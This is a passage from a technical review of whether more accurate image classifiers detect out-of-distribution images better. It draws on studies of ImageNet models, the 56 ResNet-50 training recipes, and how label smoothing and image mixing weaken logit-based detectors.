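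This mechanism depends on how the network is trained, so accuracy need not be a good guide across training methods. In a test on bird species, Vaze and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that used ordinary training and the maximum logit with one that used ARPL. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 86.2% and 85.9%, but their AUROCs on the easier set of unseen species differed much more, at 88.3% and 83.5%. The same comparison on ImageNet slightly favoured the less accurate model. Vaze and colleagues also caution that the trend was less clear at very high accuracies, either because AUROC was near its ceiling or because the relationship weakens there.

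### A comparison of 525 ImageNet classifiers

The broadest evidence comes from Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 publicly available classifiers, again with outliers from ImageNet-21k. They first removed the 1,000 training classes from that dataset, along with any class that overlapped with one. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a training class, and "pool table" because its pictures often contain pool balls.

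They then sorted the remaining classes by difficulty, separately for each model:

1. For each outlier class, they averaged the model's softmax confidence over 150 images. A higher average means the class is harder to reject.
2. They ordered the classes from lowest to highest average and formed every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in that order.
3. They picked 11 of these groups, evenly spaced from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and measured AUROC on 50 other images per class.

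A fixed set of hard outliers can be biased against one model. ImageNet-O, an earlier test set, consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 failed to reject them, and every other model in the comparison outperformed ResNet-50 on it. Sorting the outliers separately for each model avoids this bias, but two models are then usually tested on different outliers at the same level.

Two models can still be compared at level 10. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 60% on its own hardest group and model B has 55% on its own. No group is harder for A than its own hardest group, so A must score at least 60% on B's hardest group and is therefore better than B there. The same reasoning works in reverse at level 0, but not at the levels between.

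Galil and colleagues found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and average AUROC, and correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 at difficulty levels 0 to 8. No other factor they examined, including parameter count, input image size and feature vector length, had a stronger overall link with detection. Accuracy was less informative at the two hardest levels, where AUROC approached chance. Some of the outliers at those levels are hard for people too. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly pictures as monarchs, a training class that looks almost identical.

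The correlation was much weaker among the most accurate fifth of the models, at 0.34 to 0.43. In that group, a better predictor of detection was how well a model's confidence separates its correct labels from its mistakes. The section on choosing a model discusses this measure.

These correlations are for AUROC, so they do not directly show how accuracy relates to FPR95. They are also for softmax confidence, and other scores can reorder the models. Using the maximum logit instead made detection worse for most of the 525 models, but improved it by 10.6% for ViT-L/32-384, which was already the best. (ViT stands for vision transformer, a network design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.)

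### Restriction of range

A correlation usually shrinks when the models being compared have similar accuracies, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Let r be the correlation among all models, and let u be the standard deviation of accuracy in the selected group divided by that among all models. The expected correlation in the selected group is

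r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²).

The formula assumes that AUROC is a linear function of accuracy plus random scatter of constant variance. If both quantities are in units of their standard deviations, the line has slope r and the scatter has variance 1 − r². Selecting models by accuracy reduces the variance due to the line to r²u² but not the scatter, so the correlation weakens.

With r = 0.65 and half the original spread in accuracy (u = 0.5),

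r′ = 0.325 / √(0.5775 + 0.1056) ≈ 0.39.

The value of 0.39 is an illustration, not a measurement from the study, and the formula applies to Pearson's coefficient, whereas Galil and colleagues report Spearman's. Still, it is in the middle of the range they found for the top fifth. If accuracies were normally distributed, keeping only the top fifth would reduce their spread to about 47% of the original, and the formula would give 0.37. The weaker correlation therefore does not prove that accuracy matters less among the best models.

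The lower correlation, 0.39, is still the more relevant one for choosing a model, because the candidates are usually all fairly accurate. If accuracy and AUROC were jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.65 would mean that the more accurate of two random models also had the higher AUROC about 73% of the time. At 0.39, this falls to about 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

### Size, pretraining and architecture

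The 525 classifiers differ in many ways besides accuracy, and some of these differences may improve both accuracy and detection. This confounding can hide how accuracy relates to detection among the models someone is choosing between. In the following invented example, family B has had more pretraining than family A.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 74% | 80% |
| A2 | 76% | 79% |
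| A3 | 78% | 78% |
| B1 | 82% | 88% |
| B2 | 84% | 87% |
| B3 | 86% | 86% |

Across all six models, Spearman's rho between accuracy and detection performance is 0.54, but within each family the most accurate model is the worst detector. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide for an engineer who has already chosen family B.

Model size could confound the link between accuracy and detection. Galil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and AUROC at the middle difficulty level. Within families, the correlation varied widely, from 0.91 for vision transformers and 0.79 for ResNets to −0.85 for Res2Net and −0.94 for Twins. Size alone probably does not explain the link, because accuracy correlated with detection clearly more strongly than size did. That could not happen in a simple linear model where size was the only connection. Size could more easily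 explain the near-perfect correlations that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets, because networks in one family often differ mainly in size.

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Pretraining improved detection, especially of the easier outliers. But the test outliers also came from ImageNet-21k, so a pretrained model may already have seen labelled examples of the supposedly unknown classes. Its advantage may therefore not extend to objects that are new to it. Vaze and colleagues raise the same concern about a vision transformer that departed from the trend in their ImageNet test.

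The effects of architecture and training recipe are also hard to separate. The best detectors among the 525 models were vision transformers, but vision transformers trained with some other recipes were not exceptional, even with a similar amount of data. When Galil and colleagues looked at each architecture separately, the more accurate models still tended to be better detectors in most of them, though most architectures had too few models for firm conclusions.

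An earlier preprint by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), contains a clear case of differences between model families cancelling out. It examines how well confidence separates correct labels from mistakes on in-distribution images, a different task from detecting outliers. Among 484 models, this ability had almost no overall correlation with accuracy, yet individual families tended to show strong correlations, some positive and some negative. To separate accuracy from the effects of architecture and training data, researchers need to hold both fixed, as Krumpl and colleagues later did with 56 versions of ResNet-50.

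### Insects and smaller training sets

Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*, tested the finding of Vaze and colleagues on a practical task. They trained 45 classifiers, 15 for each of three architectures, to recognise 142 insect species that matter to agriculture, using photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 80% to 97.5%. The outliers were iNaturalist photographs of anything other than insects.

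AUROC clearly rose with accuracy in only one case, a ResNet-50 with the energy score. On the two larger networks, VGG11 and RegNetY32, the energy score did not improve with accuracy. Softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance improved slightly or not at all on all three networks. The accuracies covered more than 17 points, so a narrow range is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. Saadati and colleagues suggest that the correlation disappears in networks with many parameters, but three architectures are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences in design. The energy score almost always gave the best results, so for this task choosing a better detector was a more dependable way to improve detection than raising accuracy further.

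In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, once with all the training images and once with 10% of them. Accuracy was 95.75% with the full set and 82.21% with the smaller one. The table shows AUROC for two detectors, neither tuned on outliers.

| Outliers | Softmax, 10% of data | Softmax, all data | Mahalanobis, 10% of data | Mahalanobis, all data |
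|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 72.7% | 89.7% |
| House numbers | 60.5% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 75.4% | 74.3% | 65.9% | 76.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 74.7% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 81.2% | 93.2% | 82.0% | 94.9% |

More training data improved accuracy, and in nine of the ten comparisons it also improved detection. But the gain in accuracy was a poor guide to how much detection would improve. With softmax confidence, the same 13.5-point gain in accuracy came with anything from a 34.5-point rise in AUROC to a fall of about one point. When Tajwar and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature of 1,000 before applying softmax, AUROC on the faces fell further with the full training set, from 75.0% to 67.6%.

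### A reported reversal on larger datasets

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), which shares two authors with *Open-Set Recognition*, reports that detection improves with accuracy on small datasets but worsens with it on large ones. This seems to contradict the earlier ImageNet results, but the earlier study compared many architectures, whereas the new trend line rests on only four training methods, with AUROC averaged over several detection scores. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for the trend.

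Two of the four methods are versions of Outlier Exposure, which also trains the network to give every class equal probability on unrelated images. Wang and colleagues found that this works well when the added images resemble the outliers in the test, and that such images are much harder to find for large datasets. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised average AUROC with softmax confidence from 93.41% to 98.57%, but on large datasets it often did worse than ordinary training. The plot has only four points, so this difference between datasets could determine the direction of the trend, whatever the effect of accuracy.

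The choice of test images also matters. The large-scale benchmark includes new classes as well as corrupted photographs and artistic renderings of familiar ImageNet classes, which are shifted images rather than outliers in the sense used here. When both used the maximum logit, Outlier Exposure with added pictures of places scored higher than ordinary training on the new ImageNet classes but lower on the corrupted photographs and renderings. The caption of the accuracy plot does not name the test sets that were averaged. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that accuracy itself harms detection on large datasets.

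A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues added the image-blending method MixUp to the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 95.45% to 95.81%, but average AUROC with the maximum logit fell from 94.38% to 86.57% on outliers from other datasets. AUROC rose slightly, from 90.32% to 90.65%, on tests with held-out classes, like those in the original study.

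## One architecture, 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, which avoided the confounding that affects mixed collections of classifiers. They found that detection improved with accuracy up to the level that the original ResNet-50 recipe reaches, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

### What stayed fixed and what varied

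Each architecture produces features with its own typical statistics. A detector that relies on those statistics can do well on one architecture and badly on another, regardless of their accuracies. Using a single architecture removes this effect and the effect of network size.

Krumpl and colleagues adapted a collection of trained networks that Gavrikov and Keuper assembled for *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). Gavrikov and Keuper had fixed the architecture for the same reason, and they tested whether biases such as relying on texture more than shape predict a network's accuracy on altered images. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when all the networks were ResNet-50s.

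All the models were also trained only on ImageNet, so pretraining could not have exposed them to the outlier classes. Such exposure was a possible problem in the comparison of 525 classifiers. The developers also did not optimise the models for detecting outliers.

The recipes fall into six categories. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most confuses the network, so that it learns to resist such attacks. Augmentation methods transform the training images, for example by rotating, recolouring or blending them. Self-supervised and contrastive methods first teach the network which images are similar, mostly without labels, and then train the classifying layer. "Improved recipes" combine several changes to raise accuracy. The other two categories have one model each: the original recipe, used as the baseline, and a network whose spatial filters keep random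 weights. The table uses the supplement by Krumpl and colleagues to give the ranges of accuracy and mean FPR95 in each category.

| Category | Models | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe (baseline) | 1 | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.6–75.9% | 42.3–73.2% |
| Augmentation | 22 | 60.2–78.6% | 40.2–58.9% |
| Self-supervised and contrastive | 7 | 69.0–77.4% | 40.2–63.4% |
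| Improved recipes | 10 | 77.5–80.9% | 47.5–72.6% |
| Random filters | 1 | 74.9% | 66.2% |

Two of the augmentation models may be the same network under two names. Their accuracies are identical, and their AUROC and FPR95 values differ by a few hundredths of a point.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each model. Seven use the logits or softmax probabilities, four use the features just before the logits, and seven combine the two. Two use features from several depths of the network, and one uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the network's weights would affect its output.

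The eight outlier sets form four groups. The near sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, contain photographs of classes similar to those in ImageNet. The far sets contain photographs from iNaturalist, pictures of textures, and a selection from OpenImages. The "extreme" sets contain handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The synthetic group contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

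Some detectors have adjustable settings, such as the level at which ReAct caps the features. The usual defaults suit networks trained with the original recipe, so Krumpl and colleagues retuned the settings on validation images that included outliers. This makes the comparison between recipes fairer, but in practice outliers may not be available for tuning.

### Detection improves up to the baseline and then declines

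Across all 56 models, accuracy had almost no rank correlation with out-of-distribution detection performance. Spearman's rho was 0.04 for AUROC and −0.04 for FPR95. For AUROC, rho was 0.38 among models at or below the baseline's 76.19% accuracy and −0.08 among those at or above it. In plots, AUROC rises and then falls as accuracy increases in all four groups of outliers.

Of the 26 models that are more accurate than the baseline, only two detected outliers better on average. Both use augmentation, one with AutoAugment, which applies image transformations chosen by an automated search, and the other with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image. All ten improved recipes did worse than the baseline on both AUROC and FPR95.

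The table shows six of the models in order of accuracy. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all detectors and outlier sets.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe (baseline) | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 79.07% | 72.55% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.54% | 40.22% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| timm C2 | 79.97% | 83.42% | 47.52% |
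| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

TorchVision 2 is the recipe used to train the newer torchvision ResNet-50. Xiong and colleagues also found that this version was worse at out-of-distribution detection than the older one. The two recipes labelled "timm" come from the software library of that name.

The accuracies of timm A3, AutoAugment and MixUp are within 0.10 points of each other. A difference that small could come from the random seed alone. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) used the related recipe A2 to train 100 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seed, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 points. Yet mean FPR95 is 40% for AutoAugment, 53% for MixUp and 73% for timm A3. Choosing among the three by accuracy would in effect be choosing at random, and could nearly double the number of outliers accepted.

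Other pairs of models also have nearly equal accuracy but different FPR95 values. Two self-supervised methods, DINO and SwAV, have accuracies of 75.32% and 75.33% but FPR95 values of 40.19% and 53.38%. Among the improved recipes, timm C2 and timm D have accuracies of 79.97% and 79.95% but FPR95 values of 47.52% and 57.26%.

Large differences in accuracy can also be misleading. One network was trained only on ImageNet pictures redrawn in artistic styles, which removes most of the original texture. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.22%, over 20 points below TorchVision 2, but its FPR95 was almost 16 points better, at 47.16%.

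DINO has the lowest mean FPR95 of the 56 models, although it is slightly less accurate than the baseline. However, its AUROC is 87.46%, below the baseline's 89.07%. Which of the two models detects outliers better therefore depends on the measure, even after averaging over many detection methods and outlier sets.

Krumpl and colleagues tested only one trained network per recipe, so they could not measure how much detection varies between training runs. That variation alone may explain the 1.8-point gap in FPR95 between AutoAugment and the baseline. It is much harder to explain the 32-point gap between AutoAugment and timm A3 that way.

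It is unclear from these pairs which part of a recipe is responsible. The A3 recipe trains for 100 epochs on images reduced to 160 by 160 pixels, blends images with MixUp and CutMix, and uses a loss that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. AutoAugment differs in several of these respects, including its schedule of 270 epochs.

### The rise comes mostly from adversarial training

Krumpl and colleagues also computed the correlation between accuracy and AUROC within each family. It was not statistically significant for the augmentation, self-supervised or improved-recipe models. For the adversarially trained models it was 0.38, the same as for all models up to the baseline.

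These 15 adversarially trained models differ mainly in the strength of the attack during training. The attack budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. In ten of the models, ε limits the overall size of the change, and the table shows four of those ten.

| Attack budget ε | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 75.90% | 42.27% |
| 0.5 | 73.22% | 48.06% |
| 1 | 70.50% | 51.61% |
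| 5 | 56.15% | 71.33% |

In adversarial training, a stronger attack lowers accuracy and weakens detection. Krumpl and colleagues note that this training also compresses the margins between logits, which could harm detection directly. The correlation between accuracy and detection may therefore reflect a shared cause, so raising accuracy by some other means might not improve detection.

Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the adversarially trained models are "extremely homogenous" compared with the rest of the collection, because they share all their training settings except those of the attacker. In their own study, correlations within this group often differed from those among other models, and were sometimes reversed. The 15 models are closer to two series of measurements, one for each way of limiting the attack, than to 15 separate recipes.

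Calculated from the averages in the supplement, rho between accuracy and mean FPR95 is −0.72 for the 30 models up to the baseline's accuracy, so the more accurate models are clearly better at detection. Without the adversarially trained models, rho weakens to −0.43, which is too weak to rule out chance with only 15 models left. Few engineers would choose a model from this accuracy range anyway, unless they needed its resistance to attacks.

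The decline above the baseline is largely a difference between families. The 15 augmentation models above the baseline average 77.3% accuracy and 46.1% FPR95, while the ten improved recipes average 79.7% and 57.1%. Within the improved recipes, rho between accuracy and mean FPR95 is 0.21, but it rises to 0.67 if timm A3 is left out. A correlation that depends so much on one model is weak evidence about the role of accuracy. There is clearer evidence that the recipes with the highest accuracy tend to weaken detection, by amounts that vary a great deal.

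### Why the reported correlations are so small

The correlations that Krumpl and colleagues report are weak, yet most have p-values far below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship. With 27 independent models, a rho of −0.08 would have a p-value of about 0.7.

The p-values are tiny because the calculation pools every combination of model, detector and outlier group, which gives at least 56 × 21 × 4 = 4,704 points. These points are not independent. Each model's accuracy appears at least 84 times, many of the detectors are similar, and every model is tested on the same outliers. There are still only 56 recipes, so the p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. In their own study, Gavrikov and Keuper used one value per model and shuffled the values among the models many times to see how often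 chance alone produced a correlation as strong.

Pooling also makes the correlations smaller. Accuracy has only one value per model, so it cannot account for any differences between detectors or outlier groups. It can at most account for differences between the models' average AUROCs, which make up 9.69% of the total variance in this experiment. Since the square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variance that a straight line explains, the pooled correlation could not exceed

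√0.0969 ≈ 0.31

even if accuracy predicted each model's average AUROC perfectly. Spearman's rho has no such exact limit, but the same scatter weakens it too.

The table compares the pooled values for AUROC with correlations calculated from the published averages, using one value per model.

| Models | Pooled, AUROC | One value per model, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the baseline (30) | 0.38 | −0.72 |
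| From the baseline up (27) | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| All 56 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The first two rows both include the baseline, and the signs for AUROC and FPR95 differ because a lower FPR95 is better. With one value per model, both the rise and the fall are much stronger than in the pooled figures. For mean AUROC, the correlation is −0.58 among models at least as accurate as the baseline. Over all 56 models the two trends cancel, so accuracy still has almost no relationship with detection.

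The fall is also hard to attribute to restriction of range. The models at or above the baseline's accuracy differ by less than five points. So narrow a range would weaken a positive relationship between accuracy and detection, but it should not make the relationship clearly negative.

### How much depends on the model, the detector and the outliers

Krumpl and colleagues used a three-way analysis of variance, which divides the total variance into parts, to find out where the differences in AUROC come from. A main effect is the part due to one factor alone, such as some detectors having a higher average AUROC than others. An interaction is the part due to combinations of two factors producing results that their separate averages do not predict.

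Suppose detector X has an AUROC of 90% with model P and 80% with model Q, while detector Y has 80% with P and 90% with Q. Both models and both detectors average 85%, so there are no main effects, and the whole difference is an interaction between model and detector. Anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that neither choice matters.

| Source of variation | Share of variance in AUROC |
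|---|---|
| Outlier group | 34.2% |
| Model and detector interaction | 21.1% |
| Model | 9.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector and outlier group interaction | 5.3% |
| Model and outlier group interaction | 3.4% |
| All three together | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The outlier group accounts for the largest share, mainly because near outliers are much harder to detect than the others. The interaction between model and detector is second, and it is larger than the main effects of model and detector combined. How a recipe and a detector work together is therefore more informative than how well either does on average. Accuracy can explain at most the 9.7% attributed to the model, and it explains less than that because the pairs of models with equal accuracy still differ in detection performance.

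These percentages would change with a different collection. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near outliers, the outlier group's share fell to about 7% and the model–detector interaction's share rose to about 34%. Most detectors struggle with near outliers whatever the model, which hides differences between model–detector pairings. Leaving out the far outliers instead reduced the interaction's share to 16.5%, its lowest value in these checks.

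AUROC often varied more between models on extreme and synthetic outliers, which should be easy to detect, than on near outliers. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layer's features may have lost the information that identifies such simple images. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, remained fairly steady on them.

### Specialised and steady detectors

Researchers usually develop and test post-hoc detectors on networks trained with the original recipe. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on selecting detectors under a limited budget, describes a "recurring assumption" that a detector's effectiveness on a benchmark is a stable property. The large interaction between model and detector contradicts this assumption.

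ReAct is a clear example, because it depends on a pattern of high activations that other recipes change. The table shows FPR95 on iNaturalist photographs for ReAct and the maximum logit.

| Recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe (baseline) | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct accepts about half as many outliers as the maximum logit with the baseline recipe, but more than the maximum logit with TorchVision 2. Its rate there is not far from the 95% that an uninformative score would give. Poor default settings probably don't explain this, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for this comparison.

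SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, is similarly specialised but more successful. When the 21 detectors were ranked on each model, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15. But its results varied widely, and were at or near their best with the baseline recipe. GRAM came second, with an average rank of 6.54 and a narrower confidence interval. Its AUROC was on average only 1.74 points lower with the other recipes than with the baseline. The average drop was 2.17 points for fDBD, which measures how close an image's features are to the classifier's decision boundaries.

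This complicates the finding that detection declines above the baseline, because the decline is an average over all 21 detectors. That average includes pairings that no careful engineer would deploy, such as ReAct with TorchVision 2. Suppose model P has an AUROC of 92% with one detector and 60% with another, while model Q has 80% and 78%. Q has the better average (79% versus 76%), but P is the better choice for anyone who can identify its good detector.

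As accuracy rose above the baseline, AUROC fell steeply for SCALE and ReAct but hardly at all for GRAM or for GEN, a detector based on the softmax probabilities. It did not fall for KLM, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical pattern for each class, but KLM was one of the weaker detectors overall. With a suitable detector, then, high-accuracy recipes can do little harm. But the steadier detectors did not improve strongly either, so the expectation that extra accuracy brings better detection still fails.

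Finding a suitable detector is difficult because the best pairing of recipe and detector can depend on the outliers, which developers usually do not know in advance. An average over 21 detectors exaggerates the risk for someone who can test pairings on realistic outliers. It may understate the risk for someone who picks a detector from a benchmark based on the original recipe, since some of the detectors that do best on that recipe lose the most performance on others.

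### A small check on vision transformers

All of these results are for ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 vision transformers, each trained with a different recipe and, like the ResNets, only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate than many of the ResNets but did not detect outliers better. Nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM still worked fairly well on them, while detectors that reshape activations did much worse than on the ResNets.

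This agrees with the main experiment, but four models are too few to establish a trend among transformers. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would be identical or exactly reversed one time in 12. The check also excludes transformers pretrained on larger image collections, which people often use in practice. It does support the narrower point that a detector developed on ResNets may not transfer to another architecture.

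## How label smoothing and image mixing raise accuracy and weaken detection

Modern training recipes change many things at once, so comparing finished models doesn't show which change weakens detection. Xiong and colleagues examined the components of torchvision's newer recipe and found that label smoothing and blending training images cause most of the decline. Both techniques replace a training image's all-or-nothing label with one that divides the probability among classes.

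### Softening the labels

In ordinary training, the target for an image is a probability of 1 for its true class and 0 for every other class. **Label smoothing**, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, spreads a small share β of the probability evenly over all C classes:

target for the true class = 1 − β + β/C

target for each other class = β/C

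With the usual β of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. On average, this has the same effect as replacing the label with a randomly chosen one 10% of the time. Label smoothing is meant to stop the network from becoming overconfident.

**MixUp**, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) in *mixup*, blends two training images x and x₁ pixel by pixel, and blends their labels y and y₁ in the same proportion:

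x′ = (1 − m) x + m x₁

y′ = (1 − m) y + m y₁

If m is 0.3, a beagle blended with a fire engine has a target of 0.7 for "beagle" and 0.3 for "fire engine". **CutMix**, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead. With a mask M that is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it,

x′ = (1 − M) x + M x₁ (pixel by pixel),

and the labels mix as before, with m now the share of the area that the rectangle covers.

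The training program picks m at random for each blend. With torchvision's settings, about two-thirds of MixUp blends take at least 90% of their content from one image. For CutMix, every value of m is equally likely, so only a fifth of its blends are that uneven.

These methods raise accuracy by making the training images harder to memorise. Yun and colleagues report that CutMix added 2.28 points to the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. They also concluded that it improves a classifier's uncertainty estimates, but most of the evidence below suggests the opposite for detectors that use the logits.

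### The older and newer torchvision models

Torchvision calls its older models v1 and its newer ones v2. The v1 training recipe only crops, resizes and flips the images. The v2 recipe adds label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix, along with several changes that don't change the labels. ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.18% with v1 and 80.92% with v2. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' detection results on ImageNet, averaged over near and far outliers.

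| Detector | AUROC, v1 | AUROC, v2 | FPR95, v1 | FPR95, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 53.02% | 84.75% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 49.62% | 90.59% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 44.81% | 72.07% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.64% | 79.91% | 52.50% | 55.09% |

ASH removes the smaller activations and rescales the rest before computing a logit-based score. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a term that is larger when an image's features point in the same direction as those of confidently classified training images. The FPR95 of nearest neighbours, the only detector here that does not use the logits, worsens by less than three points from v1 to v2. It is slightly better than the maximum logit on v1 and almost 30 points better on v2.

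The drop in performance varies widely among detectors that use the logits. Xiong and colleagues found that the AUROC of the energy score fell from 82.68% to 52.88%, which is close to chance. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from about 80.6% to 77.0%, and that of GEN, which uses the softmax probabilities, fell only from 83.31% to 82.46%.

A likely reason for the collapse of the energy score is that it equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the softmax confidence. For a given maximum logit, lower confidence therefore means a higher energy score, and outliers tend to have low confidence. Suppose an ID image has one logit of 9.1, an outlier has one of 4, and the other 999 logits are 0 for both. The maximum logits are 5.1 apart, but the energy scores are 9.2 and 7.0, only 2.2 apart. When the largest logits are small, the other classes together contribute a substantial part of the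 energy score.

### Adding one ingredient at a time

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues added the ingredients of v2 separately to the v1 recipe. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows accuracy and FPR95 for two detectors, with near and far outliers again weighted equally.

| Recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, nearest neighbours |
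|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 86.37% | 46.9% | 44.7% |
| + label smoothing | 86.87% | 57.8% | 45.0% |
| + MixUp | 87.11% | 49.0% | 45.9% |
| + CutMix | 86.30% | 64.0% | 48.5% |
| + MixUp and CutMix | 86.86% | 54.7% | 47.8% |
| + random erasing | 86.54% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| + TrivialAugment | 87.04% | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| + adjusted weight decay | 86.37% | 45.5% | 48.2% |
| + weight averaging | 86.40% | 43.4% | 45.4% |
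| + longer training | 87.01% | 46.8% | 44.9% |
| v2 (everything) | 88.08% | 69.4% | 45.3% |

Random erasing blanks out a patch of the image. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a change in brightness. The adjusted weight decay stops shrinking the parameters of the normalisation layers, and weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training. None of these methods changes the labels or raises FPR95 with the maximum logit by even one point.

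Label smoothing, TrivialAugment and longer training each add between 0.5 and 0.7 points of accuracy. But label smoothing raises FPR95 by 10.9 points, while the other two barely change it. An ingredient's accuracy gain is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on detection.

Of the individual techniques, CutMix weakened detection the most, and it did not improve accuracy in this experiment. Combining it with MixUp did less harm to detection than using it alone, perhaps because each batch of images then gets only one of the two.

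Testing ingredients separately can miss effects that appear only in combination. Doubling training from 100 to 200 epochs made no difference to detection with the v1 recipe. With the full v2 recipe, the same change raised FPR95 from 62.5% to 69.4% and accuracy from 86.74% to 88.08%. Longer training seems harmless by itself, but it gives the softer labels more time to take effect.

For nearest neighbours, results vary by less than four points across all the recipes, and the adjusted weight decay does almost as much harm as CutMix. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports a similar contrast between detectors. Training with MixUp lowered AUROC by 3.61 points for softmax confidence and 15.34 for energy, but raised it by 2.54 for nearest neighbours.

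### Different datasets and strengths

Both techniques also weakened detection with the maximum logit on small images. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised FPR95 from 51.5% to 89.6%, and image mixing raised it to about 67%. On CIFAR-100, image mixing did more harm, raising FPR95 from 56.1% to 75.9%, while label smoothing raised it to 59.5%. TrivialAugment halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10, to 26.0%, so some augmentations can improve both accuracy and detection.

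Vaze and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC on held-out TinyImageNet classes rose by nearly five points when they added label smoothing and learning-rate warm-up. They used a smaller network, only 20 known classes and outliers from the same dataset, and any of these differences might matter. The harm from label smoothing is well established for torchvision-style training on ImageNet, but it doesn't occur in every setting.

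Xiong and colleagues also varied the strength of each technique on ImageNet-200. Raising MixUp from its mildest to its strongest setting lowered AUROC with the maximum logit from 86.5% to 81.8%. When MixUp and CutMix drew m from the same uniform distribution, their AUROCs were 84.7% and 82.5%, compared with 87.0% without mixing. CutMix's stronger mixing therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap between them with torchvision's settings.

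Xiong and colleagues conclude that label smoothing weakens detection more at larger values of β, but their results only partly support this. AUROC was 84.0% at β = 0.1, 84.5% at 0.25 and 84.7% at 0.5, and it fell further only at 0.95. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 would not have helped, and they did not test values between 0 and 0.1.

### How smoothing holds down the largest logit

The reason lies in how training adjusts the logits. For an image with class probabilities p and targets y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − yⱼ, and training moves each logit against its gradient. With ordinary labels, the true class has a target of 1, so its gradient is pⱼ − 1. This is always negative, so training keeps raising the true-class logit, however confident the network already is.

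With label smoothing, the gradient for the true class becomes

p − (1 − β + β/C) = (p − 1) + β(1 − 1/C).

For β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra term is 0.0999. At a confidence of 0.95, the ordinary gradient is −0.05, which raises the logit, and the smoothed gradient is about +0.05, which lowers it by the same amount. The two forces balance at p = 0.9001, with every other class at 0.0001. The loss is then lowest when the true-class logit exceeds each of the others by

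ln(0.9001 / 0.0001) = ln 9001 ≈ 9.1.

With ordinary labels there is no such limit.

Xiong and colleagues present a proposition that label smoothing or MixUp makes the largest logit grow less in each training step than ordinary training would. Their proof approximates the change in the largest logit using only that logit's own gradient. They justify the approximation by noting that this gradient is usually much larger than those of the other logits.

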